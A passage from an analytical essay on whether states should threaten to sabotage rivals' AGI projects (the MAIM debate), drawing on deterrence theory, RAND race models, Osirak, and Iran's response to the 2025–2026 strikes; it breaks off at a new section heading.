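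The American record is just as hard to classify. In 2025 the United States allowed H200 chip sales to China, which fits badly with a determined bid for monopoly, but its tighter rules of November 2026 are somewhat more consistent with one. Dario Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" sounds like a wish for lasting dominance, but he runs a company and does not speak for the government. A desire to stay ahead can also come from fear. Mazarr opposes sabotage threats but still wants the United States to avoid surrendering a significant lead, partly so that it won't feel driven to desperate measures.

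All of this evidence is indirect. Experts do not make military decisions, and a government planning a bid for dominance would probably conceal it. Aims can also change. Mazarr says his picture could change completely if a single profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. A government would have to decide whether to carry out a threat at exactly that point, so reports of what Chinese experts thought in a calmer period would be of limited use.

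### Van Evera's tests for firmness

Since motives are hard to establish, it helps to have other grounds for choosing between firmness and conciliation. Van Evera's handout for MIT OpenCourseWare lists four considerations, two about what the other state wants and believes and two about power.

Van Evera first asks whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it knows that it is. A state that knows it is an aggressor will assume that others know it too and will take any concession as weakness, so firmness is safest. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that don't see themselves that way, such as the Kaiser's Germany, which in Van Evera's telling forgot each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. China and the United States both describe their AI policies as defensive, and many of their officials probably believe it. So even a government that is sure its rival is an aggressor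 has reason to fear that the rival will see its threats as unprovoked.

He also asks whether the other state's claims are legitimate, and whether that state believes they are. Conceding an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent, but refusing a claim that the other side sincerely believes is legitimate is more dangerous. Most governments would regard building data centers and training software on their own territory as clearly within their rights. This counts against threatening sabotage, at least until states see superintelligence as the grave escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja think it is.

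Considerations of power, however, weigh against appeasement. Appeasing a strong state is riskier than appeasing a weak one because a strong state is more likely to think that its threats produced the concession, and China and the United States are both very strong. Giving up resources is also riskier when they help the other side take more. Van Evera argues that such concessions increase a state's appetite because they increase its ability to take more. AI that speeds up the development of better AI is an especially clear example of such a resource.

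People who think that intentions are unknowable tend to rely on the two tests about power, which they can assess without knowing what the rival intends. Those tests make the case for threatening seem strong. But the rival will react according to what it believes, whether or not the state making the threat has considered those beliefs.

The tests also need adjusting, because Van Evera wrote them for states that make demands. A country that builds AGI at home may ask only that others leave it alone. If its rivals have never threatened the project, they concede nothing by letting it continue, and the country has little reason to think them weak. It would have much more reason if they had threatened sabotage and then backed down.

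### Choosing without knowing

A government that cannot discover its rival's motive can still compare the costs of being wrong. In this invented illustration, it must either threaten a rival's AGI program or reassure the rival, and higher numbers mean more harm to the government:

| | Rival is greedy | Rival seeks only security |
|---|---|---|
| **Threaten** | 0 | 6 |
| **Reassure** | 10 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is greedy, the expected loss is 6 × (1 − *p*) from threatening and 10 × *p* from reassuring. The two are equal when *p* is 6/16, or 37.5%, so the government does better to threaten above that figure and to reassure below it. At 60%, the expected loss is 2.4 from threatening and 6 from reassuring. At 20%, it is 4.8 from threatening and 2 from reassuring, so a government that assumed the worst would more than double its expected loss.

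A government can thus have good reason to threaten a rival that it thinks is probably harmless, because trusting an aggressor does more harm in this example than frightening a peaceful state. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms. Someone who believed that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence might raise the harm from trusting an aggressor from 10 to 100, and the threshold would fall to about 6%. If they also believed that a needless threat could start a great-power war, they might raise the harm from frightening a peaceful state from 6 to 60, and the threshold would return to 37.5%. Much of the disagreement between MAIM's proponents and their critics at RAND is about the size of these two harms, and evidence about Chinese intentions would not settle it.

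Threatening a security-seeker might also do less harm than it first appears. Glaser notes that a state trying to make a rival change course may want to frighten it, then offer to remove the danger if it complies. This works only if the rival believes the offer.

The example has so far assumed that a greedy rival feels secure, which is why threatening it costs nothing. An insecure greedy rival upsets the result. The threat still restrains it but now also frightens it, while reassurance still tempts it but at least calms it. The costs move closer together:

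| The greedy rival is | Cost of threatening it | Cost of reassuring it | Threaten if the chance of greed exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | 0 | 10 | 37.5% |
| **Insecure** | 5 | 7 | 75% |
| **Very insecure** | 8 | 7 | Never |

The government's losses against a security-seeker stay the same. At a 60% chance of greed, it should threaten if greedy rivals are secure but reassure if they are insecure, since reassuring then has an expected loss of 4.2 and threatening 5.4. In the last row, reassuring leads to a smaller loss even when the government is certain that its rival is greedy. The government's best option is now worse than before, and to choose well it has to estimate how frightened the rival is as well as how ambitious.

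Glaser points out that a rival known to be greedy and insecure can call for the same policy as a rival whose type is unknown. In both cases the state will probably want to combine threats with reassurance, as Jervis advised, so it may not have to determine the rival's motive before it acts. But the combination can go wrong. In Glaser's account of Ukraine, NATO offered the prospect of membership without granting it, which may have made Russia feel less secure while giving Ukraine too little protection to deter an invasion.

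## Would a threatened state slow down or speed up?

A government that cannot tell what its rival's motive is may hope that a sabotage threat will slow the rival down regardless. The threat gives the target a good reason to slow down, since few leaders want to spend billions on a project that someone else will wreck. MAIM's proponents, writing in TIME, rely on this fear when they suggest that states expecting sabotage may give up on seizing AI supremacy. But a target that stops is at the mercy of the government that threatened it. If its leaders fear that more than the sabotage, they will try to finish first.

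A threat of sabotage can also act as a deadline, because the threatened state might escape it by working faster. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before the attack comes could then prevent it. Nuclear retaliation is different, because an aggressor can't escape it by launching its missiles sooner if some of the enemy's missiles survive.

### What the target loses by stopping

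Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected to MAIM in 2025 on the grounds that halting an AI project has "essentially the same costs" as being attacked (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). A government loses its project whether it halts or carries on and suffers sabotage. The threat therefore gives it little reason to halt, and it may as well try to finish the project.

David Abecassis gives reason to think the problem is worse in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the opponent in some other way even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, which may not deter unless failure is almost certain. Abecassis expects sabotage only to cause delays, because developers watch their training runs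 closely and can return to the last good version of a model. Even Stuxnet, he notes, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides down but never stopped either, though he admits the sample is small.

To frighten a determined rival, the threatener might therefore have to threaten things other than the AI project, and Abecassis considers doing so much more dangerous. He suggests that threatening only the project might still work, because leaders often dislike gambling and might turn down a bet with good average returns if losing meant a wasted fortune or a war. But leaders who think disaster is coming anyway may take risks they would normally refuse. And where private companies build the technology, a nervous government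 may let them carry on for fear of spoiling its best chance of winning.

The target may also doubt that the sabotage will happen. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a sabotage threat can itself be deterred. Because the United States has hinted at nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks, Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Washington could encourage that view by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage and continuing to race. Domestic politics could push Washington toward either racing or settling, because critics would call a settlement surrender to blackmail, while voters who feared a war might demand a settlement.

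Oscar Delaney nevertheless thinks the United States would probably back down if China expected to lose its power and had begun serious sabotage. In his later review of the MAIM debate, he put the chance of this at 60%. He reasoned that Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. He put the chance of the whole sequence at only about 25%, because he was unsure that China would see the danger or act on it.

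### Race or comply?

In an invented example, a threatened state can either halt its superintelligence project or race to finish it. If it halts, it faces a probability *r* that the threatener will later dominate it, a loss of 20. If it finishes, it gains 5 and is safe from that risk. If sabotage destroys the project, the state loses 2 and also faces the same risk as if it had halted.

Complying therefore has an expected value of −20*r*. If *s* is the chance of successful sabotage, racing has an expected value of 5(1 − *s*) − *s*(2 + 20*r*). Racing pays when

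*s* < (5 + 20*r*) / (7 + 20*r*).

If the target does not fear domination, *r* is 0 and racing is the better choice whenever the chance of sabotage is below 71%. If it thinks domination is as likely as not, *r* is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 88%. Fear of domination makes both racing and complying look worse, but it affects complying more, because a state that races has some chance of escaping domination.

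Suppose the target thinks sabotage has a 75% chance of success. It will comply if *r* is below 5% and race if *r* is above 5%. The same threat can therefore restrain a fairly confident government and hurry a nervous one. Changing the other numbers shows what the objections and replies are worth:

| Racing pays if the chance of sabotage is below: | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage costs nothing beyond the project** | 100% | 100% |
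| **Sabotage costs another 2** | 71% | 88% |
| **Sabotage costs another 10** | 33% | 60% |
| **Sabotage costs another 2, but a target that complies may keep a project worth 3** | 29% | 71% |

The top row shows the objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in its pure form. If sabotage takes only what the target would have given up anyway, the target should race unless sabotage is certain. The objection is a little too strong, because real sabotage would probably do further harm, such as wrecking equipment or widening the conflict. The third row represents the broader punishment that worries Abecassis. That punishment makes racing much less attractive, but a frightened target would still race if it thought it had an even chance of escaping it.

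Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection by arguing that a threat can be useful without stopping a rival's AI development. They would tie sabotage to especially risky methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, to give a rival a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that went ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. They doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

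This is a good reply because a government that can keep most of what it wants has much less reason to gamble. In the bottom row, where the permitted project is worth 3, even the frightened target races only if the chance of sabotage is below about 71%, the same threshold as for a confident target that has to give up everything. But the permitted project has to be worth having. If fully autonomous research is by far the fastest route to superintelligence, a government that gives it up while doubting its rival's restraint may feel that it has given up nearly everything.

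### "And if you stop I won't"

The threatener could also try to reduce *r* by giving the target an assurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, takes this idea from the American strategist Thomas Schelling. Schelling wrote in 1966 that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with an implied promise, "And if you stop I won't," since someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

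Schelling thought a promise to leave a rival alone if it complies came more naturally with deterrence than with demands for change. A state that wants its rival to stay put is already leaving it alone, so its present conduct supports the promise. A state that orders its rival to move back a mile has to convince the rival that it won't order a second mile next week. A sabotage threat made before anyone has begun the forbidden work looks like deterrence. Once the work is under way, the target has to shut it down to comply, and it may reasonably wonder whether more demands will follow.

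Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus added assurances to a formal model of crisis bargaining in 2017. In their model, a leader who publicly promises not to attack suffers politically at home for breaking the promise. The leader will therefore settle for less, which makes an agreement easier to reach. Cebul and colleagues note that scholars doubt whether leaders suffer much political damage. The damage would be especially small for covert sabotage, because the public might never learn that its government had broken its word.

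Cebul and his co-authors emphasize power and reputation instead. A powerful state can make frightening threats, but its promises are harder to believe because little would stop it from breaking them. A record of leaving states alone once they comply can make up for this. Cebul and his co-authors tested the idea in a survey experiment that told Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, varying China's power and its past restraint. More power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible, and respondents were most likely to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances.

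The political scientist Reid Pauly calls a similar problem the "assurance dilemma" in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Steps that make a threat more believable can also convince the target that it will be punished whatever it does. Malicious code already inside a data center is an unusually clear example.

Iraq and Libya show why a threatened state would want assurances and why it might distrust them. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq might comply with most of the weapons inspectors' demands and still have no guarantee against another American attack. In 2002 and 2003, the Bush administration refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. Libya's Muammar al-Gaddafi sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for his overthrow, and he dismantled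 his nuclear program. In 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against him. Leaders deciding whether to give up an AI project would know about Gaddafi's case.

An assurance is most useful when it applies only to a target that complies. Suppose that complying lowers the chance of domination to 10%, while a target that races and suffers sabotage still faces 50%. In the invented example, racing is the better choice only if the chance of sabotage is below 41%, compared with 88% when the target faces the same danger either way. This lowers the threshold more than increasing the extra harm of sabotage from 2 to 10 would. Promising to spare every target would be much less effective, since the threshold is 71% even with no risk of domination.

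It is hard to make any promise binding on a state that may soon have superintelligence. Delaney considers how an American government might try to reassure China. Ordinary international pressure would no longer restrain a country that nobody could resist, so he finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say beforehand that would bind it afterward. He mentions that Washington could build the promise into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly. China would also need a way to verify that the AI had the rule.

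### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nuclear programs offer the best historical evidence on whether governments attack a rival's unfinished technology. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had conflicting foreign policies. The prospect of military retaliation did not seem to deter them.

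This counts against the view that fear of retaliation would make a sabotage threat empty. But none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both could. The dataset also combines attacks with plans for attacks, a difference that matters a great deal to a threatened government.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that considered attacking a nuclear program but held back. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons, or saboteurs from Taiwan, against China's program. They did neither, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the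 last minute. Fear of the military consequences helped keep the United States from attacking China and later North Korea, so retaliation may matter more than the statistics suggest.

A government that studied this record might conclude that threats of open attack against nuclear powers are mostly talk, and decide to race. It would have less reason to dismiss covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny. American and Chinese officials might also draw different lessons. Fuhrmann observes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic one. All three conditions that he and Kreps identified would apply to an American attack on China: the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests conflict, and China is autocratic. Only the first two would apply to a Chinese attack on the United States.

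### Iraq after Osirak

In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons program. The paper drew on material unavailable before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Before the attack, Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, with little steady political support for a bomb, and the reactor was poorly suited to producing one.

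Israel's attack on the reactor made Iraq far more determined to build a bomb, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and the new program wasted much effort. Even so, Iraq was nearly able to build nuclear weapons when the Gulf War interrupted the program ten years later. Nobody can know how soon Iraq would have sought a bomb without the attack.

In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on her research, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the target's program has advanced. A state that is just starting may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A state that is partway there could slow down or speed up, because the program now costs more but it also wants a weapon more, to prevent another attack. A state that has mastered the technology can recover quickly, and its officials and scientists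 have a stake in continuing, so an attack may speed up its program.

The leading AI powers are advanced on this scale because they have the engineers and knowledge to start again, although China might struggle to replace a large number of destroyed chips. Past strikes on nuclear programs caused the longest delays when the program was still far from a bomb. But MAIM's proponents would reserve the most severe sabotage for projects close to superintelligence, when the target would have the most to protect and perhaps little work left.

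Osirak is weaker evidence about threats than about attacks. Iraq was reacting to the destruction of its reactor, and Israel had not offered to hold off if Iraq met some condition. A government that has only been threatened still has something to save by complying. But MAIM's escalation ladder begins with small acts of sabotage meant as warnings, and a target might react to those as Iraq reacted to the bombing.

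### When pressure makes people angry

Threats and force make the consequences of resisting worse, so in theory they should make people less willing to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) tested whether they can instead make people more willing. American respondents considered a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In the basic version, 40% were willing to use military force to back up American claims, compared with 64% of those who read about an attack on the American military.

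That increase might have been a sensible response to learning that China was aggressive. To rule this out, the researchers compared a version in which two planes nearly collided with one in which they collided by chance and the American pilot died. Respondents judged Chinese intentions about the same in both versions, but those who read about the collision wanted a tougher response and would accept greater economic losses. Reading that the pilot had died in a storm on a routine patrol did not make respondents more determined, so the death apparently mattered because it happened in a confrontation. Dafoe and colleagues think honor, revenge and reputation explain the difference.

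They studied fatal incidents, and their historical review also suggests that deaths are central to provocation. Malicious code that quietly ruined a training run would probably anger people much less than a missile that killed a data center's night staff. In the invented example, raising the extra cost of sabotage from 2 to 10 made racing less attractive, but only because the target's other preferences stayed the same. Harsher attacks could also make the target's leaders value defiance more.

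Some evidence from Asia points in the same direction. *Stand up like a Taiwanese* reports that public support in Taiwan for balancing against China has risen as Chinese coercion has grown. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in China, leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to take tough action. This gives a threatener another reason to make its threat privately. None of these studies examined leaders' decisions about a weapon.

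### RAND's models of the race

Researchers at RAND have modeled the race to AGI as a game between two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* for the added danger if either speeds up. If only one speeds up, the slower country still has a chance *x* of coming first, where *x* is below one half. Speeding up while the other country holds back pays if

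(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this condition holds, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *c* is larger, it has the same ranking of outcomes as Jervis's Stag Hunt, so restraint depends on trust.

The model does not include sabotage, but a threat could change *x* or *B*. Suppose *A* is 30, *B* is 22, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 2.5. A country that speeds up gains 2 and loses 2.5, so mutual restraint is stable. If a sabotage threat makes a country that speeds up less likely to win, raising *x* to 0.4, the gain falls to 0.8 and restraint becomes more stable. But the threat may also convince the target that coming second would be terrible. If *B* falls to 2 while *x* stays at 0.4, the gain rises to 2.8, which exceeds the loss of 2.5, and both countries speed up.

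In a version with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues found restraint easier to sustain when AGI was unlikely to arrive in any given round, because ordinary returns from AI then mattered more than the advantage of getting there first. If so, restraint would be weakest when AGI was close, which is when a threatener would most need it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making a country's AI systems more resilient so that it has less to fear from a rival.

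*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026) does include sabotage. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other, much as the players did in Abecassis's exercises. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes made the competition worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, since repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma often makes cooperation easier.

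These results depend on payoffs that the researchers chose, so they cannot establish what real governments would do. They do show a third possibility, in which two countries sabotage each other and keep racing. In Root's models, cooperation became possible once he added dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. Abraham and colleagues also think countries will keep speeding up until they can coordinate, which would require each to know that the other recognizes the same dangers. A sabotage threat might help to establish this, but only if the target believed that the country making it feared the technology itself as well as coming second.

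## Would a threatened state hide and harden its program?

A state that keeps working under threat can improve its odds by making sabotage harder. In the earlier invented example, a target that did not fear domination would halt its project if it thought sabotage had a 75% chance of success. If thicker concrete or better security cut that chance to 70%, the target would race instead. It could also hide its progress, because a rival won't attack over a breakthrough it hasn't noticed.

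Hiding a program can start a loop, because the threatening state then knows less about a project it already fears. If it assumes the worst about what it can't see, it will want to act sooner. The target will notice the preparations and hide more.

Uncertainty can bring an attack forward even if the threatener doesn't assume the worst. Suppose a government wants a 95% chance of acting before its rival reaches superintelligence, and its estimate of the date is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. It has to act 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 months, before the expected date. If secrecy widens the standard deviation to six months, it has to act 9.9 months before that date, even though the rival is moving no faster.

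This government worries only about acting too late. In AI Frontiers in August 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also considered the risk of acting on a false alarm. American officials might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and begin sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. A government with poor information might wait for better if it feared this mistake. But MAIM starts from the premise that a country could lose its independence if it misses a rival's breakthrough, and anyone who accepts that premise will lean toward acting early.

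### Two readings of a bunker

Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening can reveal a rival's motives. If a rival protects its project and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, even after milder sabotage, they say other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps."

Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike on it to succeed. He compares this to the protected nuclear forces of the Cold War.

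The deterrence model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reading, since an aggressor that expects sabotage will protect its project in order to finish it. But in the spiral model, a frightened state also protects its project, because somebody has threatened to wreck it. Suppose that, with no threat, 60% of dominance-seekers and 20% of security-seekers would bury their data centers. An observer who started at even odds would conclude that a state with a buried data center had a 75% chance of seeking dominance. If repeated sabotage raised those figures to 90% and 80%, the observer's estimate would rise only from 50% to 53%, so a buried data center would be much weaker evidence of the state's aims.

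A refusal to negotiate is more telling, because talks don't expose a data center to attack. Inspections might, since inspectors close enough to judge a project's progress may also learn its layout and weak points. Companies also have ordinary reasons to harden their sites, especially since Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's in March 2026.

Mazarr's comparison with nuclear forces also has a weakness. A hardened missile silo protects a state's ability to hit back, whereas a hardened data center protects an unfinished project, so a rival has to consider what will happen when it is finished. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives one country absolute control. If so, rivals can leave a protected project alone and respond to what it produces. Hendrycks and Khoja expect autonomous AI research to give one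 country an overwhelming lead, possibly soon after it begins. If they are right, protecting the project removes rivals' last chance to stop it. Mazarr would therefore disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about hardening even if they agreed about the rival's intentions.

Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI. If China adopted the same policy, each country would be hunting for what the other was hiding. Protection and concealment have different effects, and it helps to separate them:

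| | Rivals can judge the project's progress | Rivals cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to sabotage** | The threat is credible, and the threatener can afford to wait. | The threatener can attack but has to guess when. |
| **Hard to sabotage** | An attack is pointless, and rivals at least know what they face. | An attack on the project is pointless, and frightened rivals may threaten something else. |

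MAIM's proponents want states to stay in the top left. Mazarr's proposal would move them down, and the more they concealed, the further right they would move.

### What outsiders can see of AI progress

The largest AI data centers are easy to find and hard to protect, but they reveal less and less about the work inside.

Arnold warned that governments would watch computing power, chips and data centers, although new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example was DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after developing it with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Arnold also expected progress to occur across many laboratories and sites, in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Spying to monitor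 a project can look much like spying to steal its secrets and win. A state that feared sabotage might spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it was.

Evidence from inside a laboratory has since strengthened his point about algorithms. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, and that public estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip sustains in practice, 100,000 chips would finish a 10^26-operation run in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips would need nine and a half months. An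 analyst who counted the chips at a large site would know that it could train such a model, but not whether it was doing so.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that a claim about "most" models allows for the strongest ones to have used more. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so chip counts remain a useful rough guide to what a country could do.

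Released models are a poor guide to a laboratory's progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, identified three internal models from August, September and November in the article's charts. Anthropic had released none of them, and the November model scored well above its best public model.

Kaplan's charts show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's figures in November and proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits. But it doesn't measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A rival with the whole curve would therefore still lack some of the information it most wanted.

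Fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja treat as MAIM's clearest trigger, is hard to measure even from inside an AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the key evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A foreign intelligence agency would have to answer the same question with worse access, and a decision about an attack would depend on its answer.

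Anthropic said it made those redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, so ordinary competition already leads companies to hide a good deal. A sabotage threat would give them a stronger reason for secrecy. Kaplan published a chart showing that his company had a model well ahead of anything it sold. He might not have published it if a foreign government had promised to disable projects that got too far ahead.

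Silence about a program can also alarm other states. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND volume she wrote with colleagues, argues that ambiguity is the main danger. She expects states to be most likely to miscalculate in a "pre-AGI zone," when they know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close a rival is. Drawing on Jervis, she notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. The important progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and companies make much of it on their own schedules. She concludes that a quick and fairly open move to AGI could be safer than a slow and murky one, and that AGI might help governments predict how their rivals would react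 in a crisis.

If she is right, a sabotage threat that slowed AI development but drove it out of sight would prolong the period she considers most dangerous. Her remedy also has problems, since it requires governments to be able to see information such as test results and the scale of training. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may be at a disadvantage. A sabotage threat would increase that disadvantage. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes much sooner, as progress in 2026 suggests, the ambiguous period will be shorter, but governments will have less time to agree on what to disclose.

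### What Iran did after the strikes

Iran's nuclear program shows how a state can respond to actual sabotage and bombing. In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage of an above-ground centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran announced that it would build an underground one nearby. Analysts call the site Pickaxe Mountain.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was already losing its ability to monitor the program before the bombing. In February 2021, as the 2015 nuclear deal was collapsing, Iran stopped allowing the broader inspections it had accepted under the deal and stopped giving early notice of new facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since then.

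On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote on the first day of the bombing that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials." The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved.

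The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. The agency has not been able to check the stockpile since, and it is still unclear whether Iran dispersed it. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In August it proposed that inspectors request each visit to an undamaged site separately, and that the two sides negotiate over damaged sites after Iran reported on their condition. They signed an agreement in Cairo in September, but Iran terminated it on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

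Iran still let inspectors into undamaged sites for some months. Access shrank further after the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026:

| Period | Undamaged sites | Sites hit in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2025 to February 2026** | Iran opened all but one at least once | Iran opened none |
| **March to early June 2026** | Iran opened only the Bushehr power plant | Iran opened none |
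| **June to September 2026** | Iran opened none | Iran opened none |

The exception in the first row was an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. The last row comes from the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Some of the early gaps arose because the IAEA chose to withdraw its inspectors for their safety during the fighting in 2025.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) quotes a letter of February 2, 2026, in which Iran said that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections impracticable, and that "the elimination of such threats" would allow further cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its legal obligations depend on the removal of perceived threats.

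By February 9, Iran had filled every entrance to the Isfahan tunnels with soil, according to Ynetnews' *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying strategic sites amid US tensions* (2026). Marine Delrue (2026) reported in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* that Iran had also strengthened two entrances at Pickaxe Mountain and covered a chamber at the Parchin explosives site with concrete. The second war began less than three weeks after Iran closed the last tunnel.

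Work at Pickaxe Mountain then sped up. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Construction continued after Iran promised in a June memorandum to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear program. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but doubted that the site was ready for enrichment. In July, President Trump said the United States would hit the area "pretty soon."

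This comes close to the full loop, because Iran had dug in after an attack, outsiders could not tell what was inside, and their suspicion contributed to a new threat. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September 2025 that satellite images could not settle the site's purpose and that inspectors should come and look, but Iran has not let them in.

Iran and Western governments blame each other. In November 2025, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the situation (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). A year later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Francois Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether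 it held nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

The order of events somewhat supports Iran's explanation. Iran at first closed the places its enemies had bombed and opened nearly all the others, then closed more after a second war. But the bombed sites included its enrichment plants and the tunnels where it stored highly enriched uranium, so a government secretly preparing a weapon would have closed the same ones. Iran's record of concealment before the strikes makes that possibility harder to dismiss. The attacks probably made an already secretive program much more secretive, but it is unclear whether the main reason was fear or ambition.

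### How AI differs from uranium

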